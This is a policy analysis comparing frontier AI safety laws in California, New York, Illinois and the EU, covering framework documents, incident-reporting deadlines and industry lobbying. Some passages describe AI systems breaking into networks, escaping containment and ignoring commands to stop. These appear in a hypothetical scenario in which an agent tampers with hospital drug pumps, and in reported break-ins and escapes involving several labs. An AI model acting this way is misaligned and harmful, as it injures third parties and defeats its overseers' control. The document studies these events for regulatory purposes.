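American companies have faced a similar rule over their privacy policies since the late 1990s. Federal law does not require most companies to have one, but the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can act against a company that breaks its published promises. In 2014 it accused Snapchat of deceiving users by telling them their messages would disappear, when recipients had easy ways to keep them. Snapchat settled and accepted 20 years of outside monitoring. If Snapchat had written that messages "may" disappear, the commission would have found it much harder to make that accusation.

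California then passed the Online Privacy Protection Act, which closely resembles SB 53. Since 2004 it has required commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. A site violates the act if it breaks its own policy either knowingly and wilfully or negligently and materially.

In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) collected more than a million privacy policies from archived web pages spanning two decades. They found that policies had doubled in length and that the median policy had become a school grade harder to read. Many also failed to disclose common tracking technologies. These trends fit the fear that liability leads companies to write defensively, but the study does not isolate the effect of liability. Websites were also collecting more data in more complicated ways, which may have made policies longer and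 harder to read. A long policy can also be precise.

European law gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, tells companies what a privacy notice must contain and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) compared versions of 6,278 privacy policies from before and after the regulation. The later versions covered more practices and were more specific on average, although some companies described the added topics only in general terms.

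Like California's old privacy law, SB 53 requires a document on certain subjects and penalises departures from it, while the EU Code is closer to the GDPR. On this evidence, the Code is more likely than SB 53 to produce specific frameworks. The comparison has limits. Regulators must deal with a huge number of privacy policies that hardly anyone reads, while a few dozen specialists read the frameworks of perhaps a dozen developers, so a vague sentence in a framework is more likely to attract criticism than one in a privacy policy.

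### How much detail California should ask for

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer and including Ziosi, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California faces as it starts to implement SB 53. The group expects early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The state's "trust but verify" approach needs frameworks to contain a minimum of detail, because officials cannot verify compliance with a statement that any conduct would satisfy.

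California has few ways to make that choice under the present statute. No state agency can issue regulations on how specific a framework must be, so the Attorney General would have to set the standard by suing over a vague framework, or the legislature would have to change the law. Governor Newsom took up the second route on 18 November, when he recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under such a law, a developer could still write a vague framework, but that would no longer reduce its obligations.

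### A comparison that could settle the question

Researchers could test the vagueness argument by scoring the same companies again and comparing them with developers the laws don't cover. SaferAI's 12 companies include several that SB 53 probably does not cover, such as Cohere, Magic and Naver. Those three scored about 10% on average, against about 25% for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. Suppose a second round found that the five had fallen to 22% while the three had risen to 12%. The gap between the groups would have narrowed by five percentage points, and the laws would be a plausible cause.

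The scores would need some changes first, because they can rise when a framework covers more topics even if its promises become softer. Coders should follow each promise from one version to the next and record whether the company kept, hedged, moved or deleted it. They should include every safety document that a developer publishes, since a promise moved to another document would otherwise look deleted. Ideally, the coders would not know which version came first. They should also rate how hard each promise is to keep, because if the liability argument is right, companies will hedge the hard ones and leave the easy ones alone.

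Even a careful study would have a small sample, since SB 53 covers so few companies. The companies it doesn't cover are an imperfect comparison group because they are smaller, train less capable models and in some cases have signed the EU Code. New York's "in detail" wording will allow a second test after 1 January 2027. If covered developers' descriptions of their practices become noticeably more specific around that date and other companies' do not, the wording of the duty probably matters more than the existence of a penalty.

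## Meeting several laws with one framework document

New York requires some developers to describe their practices "in detail", and those developers usually have to satisfy California and the European Union too. Illinois enacted a similar law in 2026 and will require a framework from 1 January 2028. A developer can write one document for all four jurisdictions or keep several, and the choice affects which of its promises a regulator can enforce.

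### Which document carries the legal duty

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework, becoming the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explains how Anthropic sorts models into tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said the framework would serve SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

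In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning safety practices as competition grew. But the law's duty to explain changes applies only to the legal document. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from its voluntary policy and explained the decision publicly, though SB 53 probably did not require the explanation.

OpenAI also keeps a legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework. But the legal document serves as both OpenAI's frontier AI framework in California and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework in the EU.

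OpenAI makes different promises about the same abilities in its two documents. The highest tier for cyberattacks in the Frontier Governance Framework closely matches the Critical rating in the Preparedness Framework, where that rating triggers a promise to halt development. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but does not explicitly promise to halt development. It does say that it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, which suggests that it would otherwise refuse.

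This difference matters for the dispute over the Hugging Face break-in, which happened two months after OpenAI published the legal document. A lawyer alleging a breach of SB 53 would probably have to start from that document, which lacks the promise to halt. The state could argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the older one for details of how it decides on releases. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began three months before the legal document appeared, so OpenAI cannot rely on that document there.

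xAI rewrote its existing public policy to comply with SB 53 instead of adding a second one. Anyone reading xAI's safety promises is therefore reading the document that California can enforce.

It is less clear which texts Google and Meta treat as their legal frameworks. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 22 September, and version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, dated 14 July. Both predate SB 53, and both companies have since published fuller frameworks. California does not require the framework to have a particular title. If a covered company published only one safety framework, a court would probably treat it as the statutory one, since otherwise the company would have failed to publish one. Meta has not signed the EU Code, so it must convince the AI Office of its compliance by other means.

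### One text against four sets of rules

The regimes share a basic outline. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all nine include four measures: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing risks and reducing them. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that California, New York and Illinois have together created a "de facto national compliance standard".

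The lawyers' conclusion holds for the ten topics, which are the same in all three states. The table shows where the rules differ, based on the state texts and METR's side-by-side guide (2026).

| Element | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code | Can one text serve all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Generally more than 10^25 | Yes, if it covers the smaller models |
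| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Same | Same | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies | Yes, if it follows the European list |
| Level of detail | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it handles them | As in California | State-of-the-art methods and measurable tiers | Yes, if it meets the New York and EU standards |
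| Readers | The public, with limited redactions | Same | Same | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | No, if the full text contains secrets |
| Review | At least yearly | Same | Same | At least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | Yes |
| Changes | Publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Send each update to the AI Office within five business days | One change log, two deadlines |
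| Outside assessment | Describe it | Describe it in detail | Describe it; yearly audit from 2028 | Independent evaluators test models, with exceptions | No, a description cannot replace a test or an audit |
| Report at release | Public; a system card can serve | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Model Report to the AI Office | No, the EU version contains confidential evidence |
| Internal use | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Regulator must agree to another schedule | Agency appears to have the same power | No regular summary | The states can receive the same summary |

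OpenAI used the term "systemic risks" to cover both the Californian and European definitions of risk. Its definition includes California's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its four risk categories follow the EU Code. The loss of control category also mentions murder, assault, extortion and theft, the crimes listed in SB 53.

The combined definition works less well for harmful manipulation, which California's law does not cover. OpenAI sets no tiers for it, calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the EU Code as requiring clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk a company identifies. If that summary is right, OpenAI's public framework alone would not satisfy the Code, although the full version it gives the AI Office may contain more.

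If a company publishes one document for both Europe and California, it must be a complete framework under Californian law, even though a summary is enough in Europe. Suppose the company gives the AI Office the exact test score that triggers its biological safeguards but leaves the score out of the public text. If the score is part of its Californian framework, the company has redacted it and must normally describe what it removed and why. The company could argue that the score belongs only to the European document and so was never redacted. The state laws do not settle whether that argument is correct. An Illinois auditor could ask for unredacted versions of whatever the company published under the Illinois act, but would have a weaker claim to a document the company wrote for the AI Office.

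Review cycles are easier to combine. OpenAI has promised to assess its legal framework at least every 12 months and to publish reasons for material updates within 30 days. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update the Model Report, which it also treats as California's transparency report.

Outside assessment is the hardest element to share. Under the EU Code, evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and on METR's reading, companies should bring them back at least every six months for their most capable models. In Illinois, auditors will check whether a company followed the required procedures and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. One firm might be able to do both jobs if it met both sets of independence rules, but it would have to write two reports. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts. This wording probably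 satisfies California, but New York could fairly ask for more detail.

### One incident and four regulators

Larkfield, the invented company whose release illustrated the EU Code, also sells its model in the three states and earns enough to count as a large frontier developer there. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, its staff learn that an agent running on the model has broken into a Lyon hospital's network and is ignoring commands to stop. At 4 p.m. on 8 March, they learn that the agent changed the settings on a drug pump and seriously injured a patient. The agent can still reach the other pumps.

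The five-day period in the EU Code starts on 6 March, because the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach. The state laws probably require no report yet, because Larkfield knows of no injury and the agent has not deceived it to get around its controls. The state deadlines therefore start with the news of 8 March.

| Deadline | Regime | Rule | Who must receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March, 4 p.m. | California, New York, Illinois | 24 hours after discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the French police |
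| 11 March | EU Code | 5 days after learning of the model's part in a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| 11 March, 4 p.m. | New York | 72 hours after reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The state's AI office, DIGIT |
| 11 March, 4 p.m. | Illinois | 72 hours after reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
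| 23 March | California | 15 days after discovering the incident | The Office of Emergency Services |
| 23 March | EU Code | 15 days after learning of the model's part in serious harm to health | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

Larkfield can cover the injury in the European report due on 11 March and would then have nothing further to send the AI Office on 23 March. If the patient died on 14 March and the company found out that day, the Code's ten-day period for deaths would end on 24 March. If the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure on 6 March, Larkfield would have had to report to the AI Office by 8 March.

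The company must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks. If it sent its first report on 11 March, the next would be due by 8 April. If it resolved the incident on 30 April, its final report would be due by 29 June. New York and Illinois let a developer file an amended report when it learns more, but they do not set a schedule for updates.

The reports also differ in content. New York and Illinois both require the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the incident involved internal use. The EU Code calls for the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. Larkfield could send the two states nearly identical notices and expand the text for the EU, but it would have to file with each regulator separately.

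California's longer deadline helps Larkfield little, because the company has to establish most of the facts for New York by 11 March anyway. It could still wait until 23 March to report to California, but California officials might see the New York report first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows DIGIT to share incident reports with "other governmental entities", and the text does not limit these to New York agencies.

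OpenAI handles safety incidents under a single internal procedure, its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers more kinds of incident than the laws do. Staff investigate each incident before deciding which regulators to tell. A company that does this is less likely to miss a required report when the team that first notices a problem knows only one law. But staff who leave the legal question until after a long investigation could miss New York's 72-hour deadline, which starts running once the company has reason to believe that an incident occurred.

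### One release and a changed threshold

Larkfield plans to release a more capable model on Monday 18 September 2028. During testing it decides that its threshold for biological weapons is too cautious, and on 5 September it adopts a new version of its framework that raises it.

| Date in 2028 | What Larkfield does or must do | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Gives outside evaluators access, leaving them more than the suggested 20 business days | EU Code |
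| 5 September | Adopts the new threshold | All four |
| 12 September | Deadline for sending the new framework and change log to the AI Office | EU Code |
| 18 September | Releases the model and publishes its transparency report, with machine-readable summaries for Illinois | California, New York, Illinois |
| 18 September | Sends the AI Office the Model Report | EU Code |
| 5 October | Deadline for publishing the new framework and a justification | California, New York, Illinois |
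| 30 October | Deadline for sending DIGIT a summary of internal-use risk assessments for July to September | New York |

Officials in Brussels would see the new threshold at least six days before the release, while the American public might not see it until 17 days after. Larkfield could avoid this gap by publishing the new text on 5 September. Its website and the AI Office's files would then contain the same framework when the model went on sale, and the Illinois auditor would have a simpler record to check.

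California and Illinois also expect summaries of internal use about every three months. Larkfield could send them the summary it wrote for New York if each state's schedule allowed the same quarterly dates.

### When a promise to Brussels becomes enforceable in California

OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk closely resembles a commitment in the EU Code. SB 53 does not require such a promise, but OpenAI made it in the document it calls its frontier AI framework, so California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company breaks it. In Europe, breaking a framework is not an offence in itself, so the promise may be easier to enforce in California than in the EU.

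OpenAI also commits to keeping the document "state-of-the-art", a standard set by the Code but not by California. An Attorney General could now argue that OpenAI broke its own framework by using an outdated evaluation. A court might find the phrase too vague to enforce, but OpenAI would have avoided the argument by leaving the phrase out.

The company limited some of its other promises to Europe. If its grounds for accepting a model's risks weaken materially, it will update the Model Report as appropriate, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. It promises a plan to correct breaches only "For the EU Code of Practice", and gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight "for EU purposes". These limits make it harder for California to enforce the European promises, but readers have to work out which promises apply to which model.

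A developer could also object that a state can enforce only the passages about catastrophic risk, because the state laws define a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate that risk. On this argument, a promise to monitor election interference would be outside the framework even if it appeared in the same document. The definition supports the developer, but the penalty provisions refer to breach of the framework as a whole, and no court has decided the point. The objection would not apply to commitments on biological weapons or cyberattacks, which the state laws and the EU Code both cover.

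As more states pass these laws, breaking a promise in a shared framework will cost a company more. Suppose that in 2028 a company uses one framework in all three states and skips an outside test that it promised. If each state treated this as a first violation, the company could owe up to $3 million, compared with $1 million under California's law alone. The Illinois auditor would probably also find the missing test, since the audit covers whether the company followed its framework. A cautious company might respond by making fewer promises in the public text and putting the more precise commitments the EU asks for only in its confidential European framework, which would leave American readers knowing less.

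The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking a Californian framework, but it could compare that public framework with the confidential one and ask why they differ. The state laws' ban on false statements is not limited to public ones. Read literally, it could apply to a misleading claim about catastrophic risk in a report to the AI Office, although state officials might never see that report.

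### Whether compliance with one law counts under another

None of the three states accepts compliance with another state's law or with the EU Code in place of compliance with its own law. New York and Illinois both specify that their duties apply in addition to duties under other laws. A European Model Report, for example, does not excuse a developer from publishing a transparency report in New York.

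California and New York can designate only federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as substitutes for their own incident-reporting rules, and the federal standards must be at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal rule then meets the state's reporting duty. In New York, it must still send DIGIT a copy of each report when it informs federal authorities, and it violates the state act if it fails to meet the federal standard. It must also continue to publish and follow a framework.

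The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted text, lets a developer satisfy the whole act by following a designated federal rule. But the rule must match the act's requirements on incident reports, catastrophic risk and independent audits. A federal law copied from SB 53 would not qualify, because SB 53 has no audit requirement. Anthropic's proposed federal law would not qualify either if Congress passed only its core elements, which include public frameworks and system cards but not audits or incident reports.

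No state appears to have designated a federal rule by early December 2026. CSIS describes a federal scheme, created in June, that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models before release. That scheme concerns testing, so it would not meet the states' conditions on incident reporting.

A provider can comply with EU law by signing the Code, following a European harmonised standard, or showing that it has met its duties by "alternative adequate means". The AI Office oversees all three routes. A company taking the third could submit its Californian framework as part of its evidence, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the document was adequate. A short description of the ten topics would probably fall well short of what Article 55 requires.

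### International standards as a common base

All three states require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, so one passage on standards can meet all three requirements. OpenAI names ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations govern their AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Anthropic has been certified under the same ISO standard, which gives it an outside check on its management system.

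None of the four regimes treats an ISO 42001 certificate as proof of compliance. The standard covers how a company organises its work and does not define when a model is too dangerous to release, so two certified companies could set very different thresholds for biological weapons risk. The certificate would still give an Illinois auditor some evidence about internal controls, which the audit must assess in detail.

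Standards are more useful for security, where engineers have older and more specific methods. OpenAI relies on ISO 27001 certification and on SOC 2 Type II audits, in which outside accountants test a company's controls over a period of time. A regulator in any of the four places could ask for the certificate and the audit report. If OpenAI let the certification lapse without changing its framework, the breach would be easy to prove, whereas it is rarely easy to prove that a company broke a promise about dangerous capabilities.

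Developers can also start from METR's sample Safety and Security Framework, which anyone may copy without permission. It draws mainly on the EU Code and dates from August 2025, before California enacted SB 53, so a company using it would have to check it against the state laws. The Code is a sensible starting point because it covers more risks and smaller models than any of the state laws. The company would still have to choose its own thresholds, since no international standard yet provides agreed ones.

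## How developers lobbied over the laws

Developers had a say in what these laws require. The record is fullest for SB 53, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed letters from the bill's opponents and, in September 2025, listed the changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". For the RAISE Act and the EU Code, there are records of who complained and what changed, but it is mostly an inference that the complaints led to the changes.

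### Who took which side in California

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*.

Their positions on SB 53 were less clear. Project Liberty reports that Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their input, and that most executives stayed neutral. Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. Google does not appear to have taken a public position.

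Anthropic was the exception and endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments that narrowed it (Anthropic, 2025). Its letter to the Assembly committee praised Wiener for choosing disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and argued that without the law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Anthropic had already influenced the text in July, when the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million taken from a transparency proposal that the company had published nine days before the hearing.

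Industry associations were more hostile to the bill than most companies were. The Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the large developers, then urged Newsom to veto it. A company can stay neutral in its own name while its association opposes a bill. But an association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member wanted, and the trade groups warned Wiener in July of "competing viewpoints in industry".

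Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, criticized the bill on constitutional grounds. Its head of AI policy and its chief legal officer argued that proposals in California and New York risked breaching the limits on how states may regulate interstate commerce, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. After the signing, the firm's head of government affairs conceded that the law included some thoughtful provisions for startups.

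### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

Journalists disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Government Technology lists OpenAI and Meta among the bill's "most vocal opponents", while Fortune (2025) wrote only that OpenAI did not endorse it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the company opposed SB 53 "in 2024", but that date fits only SB 1047.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter dated 21 August 2024, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security, and that states should keep to issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Two years later, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom in support of a bill on children's use of chatbots, in *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

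OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, but took no formal position and never named the bill. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with its requirements once the developer had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. He also offered to make OpenAI the first signatory of a "California Approach" built on those standards.

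OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already agreed to work with the federal centre. Under Lehane's rule, it would have met California's requirements without publishing a framework there, and the Midas Project could not have accused it of breaking Californian law over GPT-5.3-Codex. The critical blogger nomadsvagabonds concluded in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the proposal "directly targets the core mechanisms" of bills like SB 53. This is a fair description of the proposal's effect, though not necessarily of OpenAI's intent.

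OpenAI formally opposed the 2024 bill. Its letters did not formally oppose SB 53, but the company asked for an exemption that would have removed most of the bill's force over OpenAI. Accounts that call it an opponent of SB 53 may rest on what its lobbyists said in private meetings. According to The New Republic, OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who worked on the bill, for "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". A subpoena is a step in a lawsuit, so it does not prove that OpenAI tried to stop the bill, but it shows that the company cared about the campaign behind it.

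Lehane got a small part of what he wanted. The September text added a clause that lets California accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. OpenAI welcomed the law as a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", which suggests that it valued the change, though nobody has documented that its letter led to the new clause. The legislature gave developers no credit for signing the EU Code.

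### What changed between July and September 2025

The trade groups set out their objections in a letter dated 12 July. Four days later, at a hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with Wiener on several amendments, most of which made the bill stricter. The table compares the groups' requests with the bill as it stood after that hearing and with the law that Newsom signed.

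| Trade groups' request | Bill after the July hearing | Final SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Take away the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | He could do it by regulation | The Department of Technology recommends changes, and the legislature decides |
| Let developers describe their practices in general terms | Describe them "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic |
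| Simplify the definitions of risk | Separate "dangerous capability" test; harm could come from a "scheme, or course of conduct" | One definition; harm must come from a single incident |
| Leave contractors out of the definition of an employee | Whistleblower protection for contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Protection only for employees responsible for these risks |
| Accept existing model cards with high-level summaries | Publish results, reasoning and limits on outside testers | Summaries, which a system card can contain |
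| Penalise only intentional false statements | No exception for honest mistakes | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Allow 60 days to correct a breach | 30 days, for a first minor and unknowing breach | No such period |
| Allow redaction of any confidential information | Trade secrets, security and legal grounds only | Same |
| Cover models by their risk, not the developer's size | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | 10^26 operations, with the main duties above $500 million |

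The groups got all or most of what they asked for in the first five rows, part of it in the sixth, and nothing in the last three. In their September letter they thanked Wiener for reducing the level of detail required of a framework, which is about the closest the record comes to direct evidence that their request led to the change. They had argued that a detailed account of a company's defences might help an attacker, and that a developer should not become "beholden to use specific mitigation techniques" because it had published them. The second reason is the liability argument for vague frameworks, and the industry's own representatives made it six months before the law took effect.

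It is less clear why the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The trade groups objected to any test based on company size, and pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. By that argument, raising the threshold made the bill worse. Lehane had asked Newsom to spare startups, but a company with $400 million in revenue would not normally be called a startup. The committee listed the increase as a concession to opponents but did not say who had asked for it.

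Supporters of the bill often describe the penalty as cut from $10 million to $1 million. That is true only of the worst cases. The July text had three tiers:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing breach that endangered nobody
- up to $100,000 for a knowing breach that endangered nobody, or an unknowing one that created a serious danger
- up to $1 million for a first knowing breach that created a serious danger, and up to $10 million for each later one

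The final law sets a single limit of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. This cut the maximum fine for a developer that knowingly and repeatedly endangers the public from $10 million. It also raised the maximum for a developer that publishes a report late by mistake from $10,000, although a court would be unlikely to impose the full $1 million for that. In September, the trade groups complained about a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error".

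Two other cuts matter more after the events of 2026. The July text required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from their own internal use of models, while the final law has them send the state a confidential summary. The July text also defined critical safety incidents to include any theft of model weights and any loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property. The final law counts these only if they result in death or bodily injury. The trade groups had asked Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers" and had objected to reporting incidents that a developer does not control.

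Under the July wording, California could have argued that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in because agents outside its control had damaged another company's property. The state would still have had to prove the damage, but not that a model had deceived OpenAI.

### The outside audits that disappeared

In July, the committee and Wiener added yearly audits that would have begun in 2030. Auditors would have had to check whether a developer had followed its own safety document and report any part of the document that was too unclear to check.

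That second task would have dealt directly with vague frameworks, since an auditor would probably have had to list promises such as outside testing "as appropriate." The auditor could have seen any material reasonably necessary for the work, and would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing. The clause set no penalty for unclear writing, but the state would have learned each year which promises it could not enforce.

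The audit clause had been removed by 5 September. The committee listed its removal first among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, so the general motive is documented, but not who asked for the change. The trade groups wrote their July letter four days before the clause was added, and the parts of their September letter that the committee printed do not mention audits, presumably because the clause was already gone. In March, commenters on the draft California Report had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, but the clause's 2030 start date already addressed that concern.

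Anthropic endorsed the bill after the audits were removed, but that timing is weak evidence that it pushed for their removal. Any company that waited for the final text before taking a position would also have taken one after the cuts. Wiener also needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed his last bill, which also required audits. Some of the September cuts may have been meant to win Newsom's approval rather than to satisfy any company.

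Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that the law "was weakened after tech industry lobbying". The committee's list supports the slightly stronger claim that the bill lost provisions because its opponents objected to them, but it does not support blaming a particular developer.

### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and sent it to Governor Hochul, who had until the end of the year to act on it. The table compares that bill with the law as amended in 2026. Its information on the June bill's whistleblower rules comes from the California committee's description of the text.

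| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Barred if the model posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk | No bar |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million and $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation | No protection in the act |
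| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

Several groups pressed Hochul to weaken or reject the bill. Andreessen Horowitz directed its constitutional argument at New York as well as California. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, paid for advertisements against the bill in late 2025. The Trump administration was meanwhile drafting an order to cut funding to states with laws like SB 53. Hochul's stated objection was that the bill's obligations were not specific enough.

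None of this shows which pressure worked, but New York's amended text is better evidence than the timing, because most of it comes from California's SB 53. New York took over the $500 million threshold, the exception for statements made in good faith and the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, all of which date from the September changes to the California bill. Opponents who had won those points in California did not have to win them again in New York. Hochul could also defend copying SB 53 as a way to spare companies two different sets of duties, as developers had been asking governments to do.

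New York did not copy all of California's law. Its "in detail" wording is close to the phrase that the trade groups had persuaded Wiener to drop, and its regulator, registration and fees have no Californian counterpart. The industry therefore lost in New York some of what it had won in California, though it gained much more when the ban on dangerous releases was removed.

### Election spending

Technology investors and executives also put money into elections. *California's newly signed AI law*, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to The New Republic, executives of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI are behind a super PAC with over $100 million. Voters and legislators may treat an executive's money as a decision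 by the company, though the two are different.

That super PAC, Leading the Future, chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The spending makes more sense as a warning to legislators elsewhere who were considering similar bills than as part of the campaign to weaken the RAISE Act. Both houses had already passed the act, and the decision then lay with Hochul, who settled the amendments with the legislature a month later. It is hard to know how many legislators took the spending as a warning, since there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

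### The drafts of the EU Code

The experts who wrote the EU Code published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The Commission also held separate workshops for model developers, which gave them a channel that most other commenters lacked.

In February 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, publicly objected to the draft rules on copyright and outside testing of models. The testing rule survived, with exceptions for models that are similarly safe to older ones and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions address part of Google's complaint, but drafters worried about cost or the shortage of evaluators could have added them without Google's prompting.

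The clearest deletion from the mandatory risks was large-scale discrimination. Early drafts required every signatory to assess it, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider. Civil society groups objected. A shorter mandatory list suits developers, but there was also a legal case for the change, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can discriminate. It is not clear from the change alone which reason was decisive.

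Developers had leverage in Brussels that they lacked in California because the Code was voluntary. Its drafters needed companies to sign it, and any company could refuse, as Meta did. OpenAI signed and then argued against separate Californian rules, with Lehane telling Newsom that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated" in the state.

### OpenAI's call for a stronger SB 53

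On 21 August 2026, a month after acknowledging its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post, its global affairs team called the law an "important foundation" and proposed two additions. The first would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The second would require developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

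Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. She adds, citing Politico, that the escapes OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer did not trigger any California disclosure rule. OpenAI's proposal addresses that gap by covering a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. The July 2025 draft might have done something similar before the industry's objections narrowed it.

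The obvious explanation is that OpenAI was responding to its own failures. It had just learned from a badly contained test what its models could do, and it had paused some internal work on a more advanced model, Astra, until it could improve security. California's Attorney General was also investigating the company, so it had reason to show officials that it took the problem seriously.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, suggested another motive in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He argued that monitoring, safety staff and internal reviews would cost smaller developers more than they could easily afford, creating a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI's own statements help his case. It said that the new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to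 frontier research". A year earlier, it had argued for lighter state rules because of the burden on smaller firms, writing in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

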